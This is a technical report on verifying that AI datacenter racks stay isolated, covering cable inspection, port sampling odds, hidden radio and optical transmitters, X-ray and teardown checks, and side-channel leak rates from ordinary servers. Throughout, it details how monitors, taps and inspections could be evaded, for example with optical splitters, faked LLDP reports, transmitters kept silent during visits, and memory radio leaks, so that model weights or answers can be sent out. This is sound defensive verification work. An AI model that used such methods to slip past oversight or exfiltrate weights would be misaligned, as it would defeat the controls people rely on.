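One of NVIDIA's example messages reports a coolant temperature of 37.590332 °C, with a timestamp in milliseconds. Nobody needs the temperature to a millionth of a degree, and the extra digits could carry hidden data. The verifier could ask for a small gateway that rounds each reading, forwards it on a fixed schedule and rejects everything else. A diagram in M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) shows many sensors feeding into one message service behind a firewall, which would be a natural place for the gateway. NVIDIA recommends encrypting this connection, which helps protect it from outside hackers, but an inspector would prefer unencrypted readings that a tap can check.

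### Degrees of disconnection

"Disconnected" could mean several things when an operator reports it of a link, and how much an inspector can confirm depends greatly on which one the operator means. The times in the table are rough estimates for a single link.

| State of the link | What an inspector can establish | Time to reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Port disabled in software | The operator's equipment reports the port as off | Seconds, from anywhere |
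| Cable unplugged but left in place | There was a gap during the visit | Under a minute, by hand |
| Cable removed | There was no cable on the declared route during the visit | Minutes to hours, with a new cable in view |
| Port blocked with a plug and sealed | Nobody has used the port since the last visit, if the seal is sound | Minutes, but the broken seal remains |

Disabling ports in software barely counts as disconnection, because one command could bring back all 2,304 compute links of a 16-rack cluster overnight, and the racks would look the same the next morning. Plugging that many cables back in by hand, at half a minute each, takes about 19 hours of work. This difference matters a lot for hidden training, which needs links at many racks, but much less if the prover wants one link for 20 seconds.

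Once the cables are removed, the operator can also take out the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light. Each rack has 72 of these on the compute fabric, each serving two cables. Removing the network cards as well would be a stronger measure, but Lenovo lists some of each tray's data drives as connected through those cards, so the rack would probably lose storage it needs. Sealing the sockets is more practical. The debug and management sockets must be sealed too, because someone could use any socket left open. A seal's value as evidence months later depends on how well it resists tampering and who watches it.

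*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes networking equipment with a physical switch that allows either about 1 Mbit/s or the normal 400 Gbit/s. An inspector could see the switch's position, and the operator could return to training without recabling the hall. The paper also proposes monitoring the supply chain so that nobody passes off a fast cable as an approved slow one. But the switch only limits the interconnect, and even its low setting is a hundred times too fast for isolation.

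A software lock can also be much stronger than a switch setting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a "fixed set", in which each chip accepts connections only from other chips in its own pod. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change. But the evidence comes from the chip itself, which the verifier may have no reason to trust.

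### Tracing and testing cables

The prover can provide cabling drawings, but inspectors will probably learn more if they make their own map first and then compare the two. Inspectors who start with the drawings may be tempted to check only the places where a cable is shown.

Tracing a cable from end to end is slow in an AI datacenter. The *NVIDIA AI Structured Cabling Reference Architecture*, by the cabling manufacturer Panduit, says fibre densities there are four to eight times higher than elsewhere and recommends patch panels, where cables from many racks meet. In the NVIDIA reference cabling that Cankaya uses, each link passes through two such panels, so it consists of three cables. One wrong connection at the back of a panel sends the link somewhere else, even if every label at the front is correct.

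Inspectors also have to search overhead trays, the space under a raised floor and the backs of the cabinets, even where the drawings show no cables. Lenovo offers coolant pipes that enter from the top or bottom, and a thin fibre could follow the hoses in either direction. A site is easiest to inspect when the racks stand apart from everything else, because any cable then has to cross an open gap.

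For a cable with a loose end, an inspector can use a time-domain reflectometer, which sends a pulse down the line and times the echoes. In a fibre of length *L*, the echo from the far end arrives after

*t* = 2*nL*/*c*,

where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum and *n*, about 1.47 for glass fibre, is the factor by which the glass slows it down. That comes to roughly 10 nanoseconds per metre. An echo after 450 nanoseconds means the fibre is about 46 metres long. If the drawing shows 20 metres, either the cable goes somewhere else or an installer has coiled up a lot of slack, which is common enough that the inspector has to go and look. Similar instruments exist for copper cables. They should belong to the verifier, and the prover will want to be sure that they carry no data away, which is easier if the inspectors only ever connect them to unplugged cables.

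Line tests are much less useful against an optical splitter, a passive component that diverts part of the light from a legitimate link into a second fibre. Cankaya calculates the losses for the verifier's own taps, and the same numbers apply to a splitter that the prover installs. Diverting 5 percent of the light reduces the main link's power by −10 log₁₀(0.95) ≈ 0.22 dB, and imperfections and splices add at most 0.3 dB of loss. The loss from an ordinary connector is about 0.35 dB. Cankaya also cites measurements from Meta's datacenters in which received power varies by several decibels, so comparing a link with the average won't reveal a splitter. Comparing the link with an earlier measurement of itself works better, although a dirty connector can cause the same change.

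The status lights beside each port are even weaker evidence, because the device's own software usually controls them. The laser light in these fibres is invisible, so the inspector needs an optical power meter to check whether a fibre is live. If the meter detects light, the fibre is live. If it detects none, the fibre may still be connected, with nobody transmitting at the time of the measurement.

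### Reports from the prover's own equipment

Datacenter operators can check their cabling much more quickly with software that collects a report from every device about its connections and compares it with a plan. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* does this using LLDP, a protocol through which each device identifies itself to its direct neighbours. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool flags missing modules, cables that lead to the wrong device and cables that are not in the plan. Small programs on supported devices send a report every ten minutes and whenever a link changes.

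This is excellent for an honest operator who wants to find mistakes. It is less useful to an inspector because the operator also supplies the plan, as NVIDIA's *Topology Files* makes clear. If the operator includes a secret cable in the plan, the tool will not flag it. The tool can also take its plan from the network's current state, as NVIDIA's *UFM Topology Support* describes, and then every illicit cable present that day becomes part of the plan. Even the status "verified" does not give an inspector independent confirmation. According to NVIDIA's *Rack View*, a device model gets that status when the device's report matches the operator's file, and both come from the operator.

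This method has gaps even if nobody is cheating. The tool reports an "unknown neighbour" when a cable leads to a device outside the plan, but also when LLDP is switched off or failing, so the prover can offer an innocent explanation for an unplanned cable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so anyone who wants a map of the whole network has to trust the reports from all of them. An optical splitter sends no identifying information to other devices. The network map that NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* requires from cloud operators leaves out the management network, and a "switch" on it may be a logical grouping instead of a physical box.

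The prover controls the software that writes the reports, so it can make a live port look dead. The reports are still useful as declarations. If the prover has to submit its complete connection file before the inspectors choose which ports to look at, each physical check could expose a false declaration. A prover whose software has been checking the cabling every ten minutes will also find it harder to explain an undeclared cable as an oversight.

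### How many ports to inspect

Inspectors can't test every port on every visit, so they might test a randomly chosen sample. As with traffic records, inspectors who check *n* ports will find at least one illicit link with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the fraction of ports that have an illicit link.

Suppose a site has 10,000 ports, which corresponds to the outgoing data links of about 54 racks in Cisco's design, and the inspectors check 300. If 100 ports have illicit links, *p* is 0.01 and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If there is only one illicit link, the chance is 3 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the inspectors would have to check 9,500 ports. If they instead checked a new sample of 300 every month, they would need more than eight years to reach a 95 percent chance, even if the prover left the link in place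 the whole time.

These figures also depend on inspectors recognising every illicit link they look at. If they miss half of those, the chance of catching a prover with 100 illicit links drops from 95 to 78 percent.

The usefulness of sampling depends on how many links the prover needs. If each rack holds one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and the prover trains it in the ordinary way, at 1 Tbit/s in each direction, each rack needs about three 400 Gbit/s links. These occupy 1.6 percent of its 184 ports, so a random sample of 300 ports has a 99 percent chance of including at least one connected port, however many racks the site has. With Covenant-72B's compression, one link per rack is enough, and the chance falls to 80 percent, or 95 percent if inspectors check 550 ports. A random inspection that finds no connected ports is therefore strong evidence against hidden training across hundreds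 of racks, but inspectors would probably miss a prover who secretly connected only two racks.

A single link is enough to get a finished model out of the building, and no realistic sample can be relied on to find it, so inspectors have to examine every place where a cable could cross the boundary. This is manageable if there are few crossings, like the 72 customer cables of the 16-rack cluster, or if nearly every socket on a rack has a plug in it, since a new cable would then stand out. At ten minutes per rack, six people could inspect all 1,389 racks of a site with 100,000 accelerators in about a week.

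Inspectors who choose ports at random from a list will also miss any cable that isn't on the list. Inspecting whole racks from floor to ceiling would catch unlisted cables, but it is less likely to find illicit links for the same number of ports checked. If the prover concentrates all 100 illicit links in one rack, checking 300 ports chosen at random across the site still finds at least one with 95 percent probability. Two whole racks contain more than 300 ports, but two racks chosen at random would include that rack less than 4 percent of the time. Because each method can catch what the other misses, it makes sense to do some of both.

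### What disconnection costs the operator

An operator that only runs finished models would lose fairly little by giving up most of these links. The accelerators on each GB300 tray have a total of 1.152 TB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, so a rack has about 20.7 TB. A 1 TB model takes up about a twentieth of that and leaves the rest for users' conversations.

But a model that fits in one rack may still run more efficiently on several. DeepSeek's 18-server groups for generating answers relied on separate 4-server groups, which read the prompts and passed the resulting working memory to them. Together, one group of each kind has 176 accelerators, which would fit easily into a 16-rack pod but, by accelerator count, would need three NVL72 racks. If the boundary runs around each rack, the operator has to fit both jobs onto one rack's 18 trays, with perhaps three or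 four reading prompts and the others generating answers. This might work quite well, because newer accelerators have more memory and NVLink moves data between them very quickly, but it is uncertain how much throughput the operator would lose.

Operators also store the results of reading a prompt so that they don't have to process the same text twice. DeepSeek's published speed for reading prompts includes text whose results it had already stored. An isolated rack can reuse only the results it holds itself, so the operator would need to send returning users to the same rack. It also can't pass its jobs to a neighbouring rack when it breaks down or gets too busy.

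Without a storage network, each rack needs its own copy of the model. Lenovo's standard configuration has four 3.84 TB drives in every compute tray, or about 276 TB per rack, enough for hundreds of 1 TB models. The operator would send each new model once through the tapped uplink, where the tap would fingerprint it as it does all traffic, and the rack would reload it from its own drives after a restart. Sending 1 TB at 10 Gbit/s takes about 13 minutes. A company that updates its models every week would hardly notice this delay, but researchers who try dozens of versions a day certainly would. The prover could also store undeclared results on the drives, so the verifier may want to limit the number of drives.

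Cutting the links between racks makes it impractical to train a model across many of them. If the operator needs to train, or can't do without shared storage, the parties can leave those links in place and tap them. Cankaya estimates that this would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the total cost of the datacenter for the storage fabric, and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the optical parts of the compute fabric. The verifier may learn less from the taps than it hopes, because, as Baker and colleagues note, accelerators can encrypt the data they exchange. For racks that only serve finished models, removing the cables is probably both cheaper and easier to check.

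## How can hidden wireless transmitters be ruled out?

The absence of hidden transmitters is probably the hardest part of the isolation assumption to support. An inspector can follow a secret cable by hand, and leakage from ordinary hardware is usually slow, but a concealed radio can be nearly as fast as a cable and leaves nothing to follow.

### How fast a hidden transmitter could be

UC Irvine (2026) announced a transmitter and a receiver on silicon chips that move 120 Gbit/s by radio at 140 GHz. At that speed, sending a 1 TB model takes 67 seconds. The receiver uses 230 milliwatts, ordinary chip factories can make the parts, and the engineers suggest them as a replacement for copper wiring between server racks. The announcement doesn't give a range, and these are still research devices. But a prover wouldn't need anything so advanced. Wi-Fi 7, which anyone can buy, has a theoretical limit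 of 30 Gbit/s (Tom's Hardware, *Breakthrough wireless transceiver transmits data 24 times faster than 5G connections*). At 1 Gbit/s, a thirtieth of that limit, sending the model would take a little over two hours.

Hardware that wasn't built to be a transmitter sends data far more slowly. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists one radio channel from unmodified memory chips that reached 300 kbit/s with the receiver right beside the computer. That is much faster than the 1 kbit/s leak that Cankaya cites, but 400,000 times slower than the Irvine chips.

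Concealed hardware can also use light or sound. The table gives published rates for equipment designed to communicate, with the time each would take to send a 1 TB model.

| Equipment | Rate | Distance | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GHz radio chips | 120 Gbit/s | Not stated | 67 seconds |
| Indoor light links | Up to 25 Gbit/s | Within a room | 5 minutes |
| Ultrasound through steel | 17 Mbit/s | 6 cm | 5 days |
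| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m | 4 months |
| Ultrasound through air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m | 17 months |

The figure for light comes from *Data center top of rack switch to multiple spine switches optical wireless* (2020), and the figures for sound come from MIRI's survey. The experiments that sent ultrasound through steel used clean, flat surfaces and coupling gel, so a real cabinet would carry less.

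### Wireless links between racks have a long history

Engineers have wanted to connect racks without cables for years. *Wireless Data Center Networks* (Celik, Shihadah and Alouini, 2018) explains that cables are expensive to install, block cooling air and have a fixed capacity, so some links are congested while others are idle. A project called Flyways first showed that 60 GHz radio could add temporary links between busy racks. Later designs bounced the beams off a ceiling mirror to get over obstacles, and one used cylindrical racks in which every server had two 60 GHz radios. FireFly used steerable light beams instead. According to *Optical Wireless Systems for Spine and Leaf Data Center Downlinks* (2021), its designers built a prototype of the steerable device and proposed removing every cable to the switches at the top of the racks. A 2017 radio standard also covers links between racks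 (*IEEE 802.15.3d*, 2020).

The AI racks that Cisco and Lenovo describe are still connected by cables rather than wirelessly, so an inspector can treat any wireless link between racks as a violation.

Celik and colleagues put the range of a wireless link at up to 30 metres for 60 GHz radio, up to 10 metres for radio above 100 GHz, and up to a kilometre indoors for light, which loses almost nothing over the first 10 metres. All of these links need a clear line of sight, which walls, doors and cabinets block. Opaque cabinets and windowless rooms therefore already remove many possible paths.

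Narrow beams make a hidden transmitter harder for an inspector to detect. Celik and colleagues count such beams as a security advantage because an eavesdropper outside the beam receives very little of the signal, but the same is true of an inspector's antenna outside the beam.

### Sixteen typewriters in Moscow

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), by a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the best-documented search for concealed transmitters, which took place in 1984. Soviet intelligence had put radio bugs into IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Each bug sensed the movement of the metal arms that positioned the typing head, stored up to eight characters at four bits each, and then sent all 32 bits in one short burst to a nearby listening post. The first bugged machine was shipped to Moscow in October 1976, and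 nobody found the bugs for about eight years.

The discovery came from an ally's warning, not from routine inspections. In August 1983, an allied government told the NSA that it had found a bug in its own embassy equipment. Maneki doesn't name the ally, but the Crypto Museum identifies it as France, which had found a bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy that January. President Reagan approved the NSA's plan in February 1984. The agency replaced almost everything at the US embassy that plugged into a wall, and brought 11 tons of old equipment home to examine.

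About 25 people compared X-rays of each item with those of a known good one. On the evening of 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug or an anomaly, since some models had memory circuits that others lacked. They decided it was a bug because the circuits were inside a metal bar that looked solid. Of the 44 typewriters brought back, six had bugs, and further searches found ten more.

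Inspectors had nearly found the bugs years earlier. In 1978 they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. That same year, a technician checking typewriters X-rayed only the motor and the starting components because he assumed a bug would draw power from the machine. The bugs of that period ran on batteries, so he missed them.

Maneki's account is an official history that reflects well on the NSA, and she acknowledges that the agency was on poor terms with the State Department, which ran the embassy. Her criticism of earlier inspections may therefore be a little harsh. The technical findings are harder to doubt, because NSA engineers took the bugs apart and figured out how they worked.

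An inspector at an AI datacenter would have the important disadvantage of needing to negotiate for permission to open equipment that belongs to the party being inspected. The Americans owned the typewriters and could do whatever they liked with them.

### Listening for transmissions

In a spectrum survey, inspectors walk through the building with an antenna and a spectrum analyser, an instrument that shows how much radio power arrives at each frequency. They can find a transmitter if it is switched on, strong enough to detect, and within the analyser's frequency range. An analyser that only covers frequencies up to 6 GHz can't detect a 60 GHz link. Radio instruments can't detect infrared beams either, so inspectors need a suitable camera or light sensor to find those.

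A survey is weakest against a transmitter that is usually silent. Suppose the inspectors listen for eight hours every month, and the prover sends a 1 TB model once a month, in 67 seconds, at a random moment. The inspectors would have about a 1 percent chance of being there during the transmission, and a real prover would wait until they had left. Soviet operators could switch off their typewriter bugs by remote control when a search team was in the area. They also placed the signals in the same band as local television stations, and the bursts were too short for the Americans' old analysers to register. Maneki thinks that newer analysers might have found the bugs, but only with some luck.

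Permanently installed receivers remove the quiet period after the inspectors leave. How much they can detect depends on how fast the prover wants to send. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate *C* of a channel as

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. In a band 1 GHz wide, sending 1 Gbit/s requires a signal as strong as the noise. Sending 1 kbit/s requires, in theory, a signal 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The prover's receiver knows which pattern to look for and can recover it over time, while a monitor that doesn't know the pattern will probably see only noise.

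Continuous monitoring is therefore much better at catching fast transmitters than slow ones. This suits a verifier who is mainly worried about a model's weights being sent out of the building, but it gives little assurance that short answers aren't being sent.

A monitor that looks at only part of the spectrum at a time can miss even fast signals. At 1 Gbit/s, a 10-kilobyte answer takes 80 microseconds to send, so a monitor that steps through 100 frequency bands has about a 1 percent chance of watching the right one during a single burst. If the prover sends 300 such answers at random times, the monitor has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The prover would therefore risk detection by transmitting regularly, but could probably send a single message unnoticed. Receivers that watch all the bands at once would close this gap but cost more.

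MIRI proposes pointing an antenna at each pod from inside a metal enclosure, where the monitor is close to any transmitter and outside signals are weak. The enclosure and its accompanying jammers also weaken whatever the transmitter sends. The parties can also ban all wireless transmitters inside the boundary, including phones, Wi-Fi and wireless sensors, so that inspectors don't have to decide which signals are legitimate.

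MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that the prover can't work out what would go unnoticed. That would be a strong deterrent, but the prover has its own secrets to protect and will want to examine any receiver before allowing it next to the servers. The examination will give the prover a good idea of what the receiver can detect. The verifier could instead bring many sensors, let the prover take some apart, and vary where it puts the rest.

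### Searching for devices that are switched off

A non-linear junction detector finds electronics whether or not they have power. It sends a radio signal at a frequency *f*. Plain metal reflects only *f*, but a semiconductor also returns weak signals at 2*f* and 3*f*, because the current through it isn't proportional to the voltage across it. Corroded metal joints do this too, but their signal is usually stronger at 3*f* than at 2*f*, so operators compare the two to distinguish corrosion from electronics.

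Junction detectors are good at finding a bug in a plaster wall, but they respond everywhere on an AI rack. The rack has 72 accelerators and many thousands of other semiconductor parts, so one more chip makes no recognisable difference. According to Maneki, the Soviet designers also took account of these detectors and made the typewriter bugs filter out the harmonics that the detectors pick up.

The detector is still useful around the racks, on things that should contain no electronics: walls, ceiling panels, empty cable trays, coolant hoses, cabinet doors and the blank plates that cover unused slots. A hidden transmitter in a rack also needs a receiver. If the boundary runs around each pod and the inspectors have access to the rest of the hall, they may find the receiver there, in a place that is easier to search than the rack. They can't find it this way if it is in a building next door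 that the agreement doesn't cover.

Inspectors can also look for parts that don't belong in a server. MIRI points out that ultrasonic transducers have no legitimate use in AI servers and are hard to hide because they must be exposed to the air to work well. Radio antennas used to be easy to spot too, but they shrink with the wavelength. At 140 GHz the wavelength is about 2 millimetres, so an antenna can fit inside a chip's package.

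### Looking inside: X-rays, reference units and teardown

X-rays show the inside of a part without destroying it. An inspector removes a tray from the rack, X-rays it and compares the image with one of a unit known to be clean. MIRI notes that the electronics industry already uses this comparison to catch counterfeit parts, and that the SL5 Standard, written for highly secure AI systems, requires X-ray examination.

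The method can find an extra chip, a battery, a changed circuit board or a hollow space in a part that should be solid. It is less good at showing what lies under thick metal, such as the copper cooling plates that cover the main chips in a liquid-cooled tray. Inspectors would have to remove the plates or take images from several angles. They also have to image everything. The 1978 inspection in Moscow used the right instrument on the right kind of machine but failed because the technician looked only where he expected a bug to be.

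The comparison is reliable only if the reference unit has no implant, and it isn't obvious where a verifier would get such a unit. One supplied by the prover, or by a manufacturer in the prover's country, may contain the same implant as every tray at the site. Comparing the site's trays with each other would expose an implant present in only a few of them, but not one present in all. The verifier would do better to buy units on the open market through customers who have no connection with the site. That works for a rack that NVIDIA sells to many buyers, but not for accelerators that a company makes only for itself.

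Legitimate variation between units will cause false alarms. NSA staff preparing the replacement equipment for Moscow often found that the official diagrams didn't match what the manufacturer had delivered. Server makers also change suppliers and revise boards during production. The NSA therefore X-rayed and dismantled each replacement item before shipping it, and kept the results for later comparison. A verifier could do the same with every tray before installation. Comparing a tray with its own earlier image avoids mistaking a different hardware version for tampering, but it reveals only changes made after the first image.

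A more thorough check is a teardown, in which inspectors pick units at random, take them to their own laboratory and dismantle them, destroying them if necessary. The inspectors can take as much time as they want, and the prover has to guess what they can detect. MIRI recommends teardowns as a deterrent but is unsure whether the inspector or the cheater has the advantage. It offers only an intuition that a capable agency would change the cheater's calculation considerably.

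Destroying ten racks in a teardown would cost about $40 million, at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack. Tearing down individual trays seems a better use of the money. A rack has 18 compute trays, each worth roughly $220,000 if one ignores the rack's other parts, so ten trays from ten different racks would cost about $2.2 million. The prover will want to wipe or keep the storage drives, which may hold its models. Inspectors should then examine the drives on site, since a drive's casing could hide a transmitter as easily as any other part could.

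### Undocumented radios and altered chips

Sometimes a hidden radio is an ordinary commercial part missing from the documentation. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart power-grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert current from solar panels for the grid. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, didn't name any manufacturer, and couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear. That September, Reuters described a US Federal Highway Administration advisory about undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and batteries for roadside equipment, such as traffic cameras. The advisory recommended scanning for unexpected signals.

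The advisory makes it more credible that such radios exist, but it doesn't show that anyone installed them for sabotage. Manufacturers also use cellular modems for remote maintenance. A cellular modem inside a rack's power supply would break isolation whatever its purpose, so the power and cooling equipment around the racks needs the same inspection as the servers. The prover should also have to declare every component capable of radio communication, including disabled ones.

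Someone other than the prover may have installed a hidden radio. Reuters reported in August 2025, again from unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch illegal diversion to China. Most were in the packaging, but some were reportedly inside the servers. If inspectors found such a device at a Chinese datacenter, the prover could plausibly blame the verifier's government. The parties would need to check what the device was connected to, because a tracker with no access to the server's data can't send out a model.

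The best-known allegation about server implants came from Bloomberg Businessweek, which claimed in October 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside investigation commissioned by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The story is therefore poor evidence that such an attack took place, although the attack is technically possible. The alleged chips were supposed to communicate through the server's own network connection, so in an isolated rack their traffic would have to cross the tap.

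Alterations inside a chip are harder to find than additions to a board. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans, meaning malicious changes to a circuit, mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed countermeasures across these stages and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues summarise this finding as applying to a highly capable adversary, who might hide malicious functions in a circuit design licensed from another company, swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package, or change the dopants. Dopants are the impurities that give each region of a chip its electrical properties. Altering them can change what a circuit does while its layout looks the same, and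 an ordinary X-ray of the board wouldn't reveal the change.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. They also propose neutral bodies to do the checking, and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. These measures would have to start years before a rack arrives at a datacenter, so they are of limited use for the millions of accelerators already in service.

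Hardware Trojans are a somewhat smaller problem for isolation than for chip security in general. A Trojan that weakens encryption can be a handful of transistors, but one that sends data across a room also has to get radio power out of the package, past a cooling plate and through a metal cabinet. An altered chip inside a closed cabinet is therefore more likely to produce a slow, weak signal than a 100 Gbit/s link. The prover could get around this by connecting the chip to an antenna elsewhere, but an X-ray or a careful teardown might find that connection.

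### What the combinations are worth, and what they cost

These checks are much more likely to find a transmitter if the prover needs many of them. The example site with 100,000 accelerators has 1,389 racks, which hold about 25,000 compute trays. Secretly training one model across all the racks by radio would require at least one transmitter and receiver in each rack. If these are in the compute trays, X-raying 100 randomly chosen trays has a 99.7 percent chance of including at least one tray with an implant. Even if inspectors overlook half of the implants that appear in the X-rays, they have a 94 percent chance of recognising at least one. But if the prover has hidden a single transmitter in one tray to send out a finished model, the same sample has only a 0.4 percent chance of including that tray.

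To be confident that not even one transmitter is hidden, the verifier has to X-ray every tray or rely on monitors that cover every rack. MIRI estimates that the parts for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about $4,400 to $19,000 per rack. That covers not only radio monitoring but also metal enclosures, jammers and power filters, and MIRI expects the filters to be among the largest expenses. The estimate leaves out guards and inspectors, and MIRI describes it as work in progress.

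The other costs in the table are even rougher. They are based on assumed figures of $100 of labour per rack for a radio survey with a visual search, and $1,000 to remove, X-ray and replace a tray. Each cost is spread over all 1,389 racks. The ratings are judgements, because there are no measured detection rates for these combinations on AI racks. MIRI expects the parties would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting the design.

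| Checks | Transmitters in most racks | One fast transmitter | One slow or rarely used transmitter | Cost per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radio survey and visual search | Fair | Poor | Very poor | $100 per visit |
| The same, plus X-rays of 100 random trays | Very good | Poor | Very poor | About $170 per visit |
| The same, plus teardown of ten random trays | Very good | Poor | Very poor | About $1,800 per visit |
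| Survey and visual search, plus continuous monitoring in an enclosure | Very good | Good | Poor | $4,500 to $19,000 at first |
| The same, plus an X-ray of every tray before installation | Very good | Very good | Fair | $22,000 to $37,000 at first |

Even the most expensive combination costs less than 1 percent of the rack's price. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If imaging and comparing each tray takes an hour, ten X-ray machines running day and night would need about three and a half months to inspect 25,000 trays. Inspectors could do this while a new site is under construction, but an existing site would have to take its racks out of service in batches.

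Teardown barely changes the ratings in the table because ten trays are a small sample. It is more useful for checking the X-rays. If the laboratory dismantles ten trays that passed X-ray inspection and finds an implant in one, the verifier learns that it can't trust its other images either.

The hardest device to rule out is a slow implant in a single tray that transmits only a few times a year. The monitors could miss it because it is usually silent, and an X-ray could miss it if it sits inside a chip that looks normal. Even transmitting nonstop at 1 kbit/s, it would need about 250 years to send out a 1 TB model, so a verifier concerned only with model theft can tolerate the risk. That doesn't hold if the concern is short answers, because an implant can leak those in small bursts. The bugged Moscow typewriters sent only 32 bits at a time.

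## How much can ordinary hardware leak by itself?

A prover can get data past a tap without hiding a transmitter, because every server already gives off signals that depend on what it is computing. Software alone can vary those signals to send data, so an inspector who takes the server apart will find nothing wrong with it. The verifier's main protection is that such leaks are slow and short-range. Their exact speed and range are somewhat uncertain, because most published figures come from desktop PCs.

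### How a computation shows on the outside

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors, and each switch draws a little current, so the current in the supply cable varies with the chip's workload. This changing current produces a changing magnetic field around the wires, and at high frequencies some of the energy escapes as radio waves. Coils and capacitors in the power supply vibrate slightly as the load changes, which makes a faint sound. Fans speed up when the chips get hotter, and status lights blink when data passes through a port.

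A receiver can pick up information from any of these changes if they stand out from the background noise for long enough. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for radio. Parts of a GPU such as memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals, and the GPU's work varies the strength of those signals, much as a voice varies the strength of an AM broadcast. The receiver can track the signal strength over time, but it can't distinguish individual calculations.

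How much data a medium can carry depends largely on how fast it can change. A computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down, so heat carries only a few bits per hour. Slowly changing magnetic fields get through metal walls that stop radio waves, but they carry little data. MIRI's survey cites a measurement in which the field that came through 1 cm of copper was steady up to 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz. The survey therefore treats magnetism, heat, radioactivity and gravitational waves as too slow to need defences of their own.

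### Published rates

The table gives the fastest leak rates in surveys of this research. They are for ordinary computers that have no added hardware and run software designed to leak data. The table leaves out loudspeakers and screens because AI servers have neither.

| Medium | Rate | Distance | Receiver | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory, close up | 300 kbit/s | Right beside the computer | Radio receiver | Desktop PC |
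| Radio from memory, through a wall | 100 kbit/s | Behind 15 cm of concrete | Radio receiver | Desktop PC |
| Radio from memory, further away | 1 kbit/s, or 100 bit/s | 3 m, or 7 m | Radio receiver | Laboratory |
| Power line | 1 kbit/s, or 10 bit/s | On the computer's own supply line, or at the building's electrical panel | Current sensor | PC |
| Light | Hundreds of bit/s | Line of sight | Optical sensor | Keyboard lights of a PC |
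| Sound from the power supply | 50 bit/s | 5 m | Smartphone microphone | PC without speakers |
| Magnetic field | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m | Magnetic sensor | Computer inside a metal enclosure |
| Vibration from fans | 0.5 bit/s | Same table | Smartphone motion sensor | PC on a table |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Temperature sensor of a second PC | Two PCs side by side |

MIRI's survey gives the magnetic figure, the 1 kbit/s figure for power lines and the two fastest radio figures. The longer-range radio figures are from Cankaya's research note. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes the experiments with light, sound, vibration and heat, most of them from Guri's own laboratory at Ben-Gurion University. The magnetic figure is somewhat dated, because a GPU's magnetic field has since carried 133 bit/s.

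Radio from memory is by far the fastest of these channels. One PC could send a 1 TB model in about ten months at 300 kbit/s, or in two and a half years at 100 kbit/s. Both rates are far above 10 kbit/s, the limit that would rule out most bulk cheating at a site with 100,000 accelerators. With 16-fold compression, sending the model at 100 kbit/s would take about two months.

Both figures come from a 2020 experiment called BitJabber. Fewer than 1 percent of the bits arrived wrong at the higher rate, and fewer than 0.5 percent through the wall. MIRI's survey reports a range of about 3 metres with an ordinary metal computer case and more than 8 metres with a glass panel, but doesn't give the rate at those distances. The experiment used DDR3 memory, which is several generations old.

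All the other media carry at most 1 kbit/s, which is too slow for moving models but fast enough for short answers. The 20-bit message that identifies the best of a million designs would take 40 seconds by vibration and half a second by magnetic field. Heat would take two and a half hours, and the prover would need to put a temperature sensor within 40 cm.

### How the survey ranks the channels

In MIRI's survey, Cankaya tries to list every physical way around a tap, based on a three-week literature search and no new experiments. He sorts the routes into seven groups: electromagnetic signals (including light and optical fibre hidden inside solid objects), sound in air, sound in solids, sound in cooling water, electrical signals in power lines, electrical signals in cooling water, and physical access. For most groups he cites the fastest demonstrations he found, and where good ones were lacking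 he estimates what physics would allow. He believes the list is complete except for inherently slow channels, but he admits this is a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it.

The figures in the survey are hard to compare with each other. Ultrasound through steel reached 17 Mbit/s, but only with a purpose-built device on each side, while BitJabber needed nothing but software on the sending computer. The figure for electrical signals in coolant, "hundreds of kbps or more", is a calculation that Cankaya labels as not independently verified. (He works it out as 1.5 Mbit/s before rounding down, although his own inputs give about 1.1 Mbit/s.)

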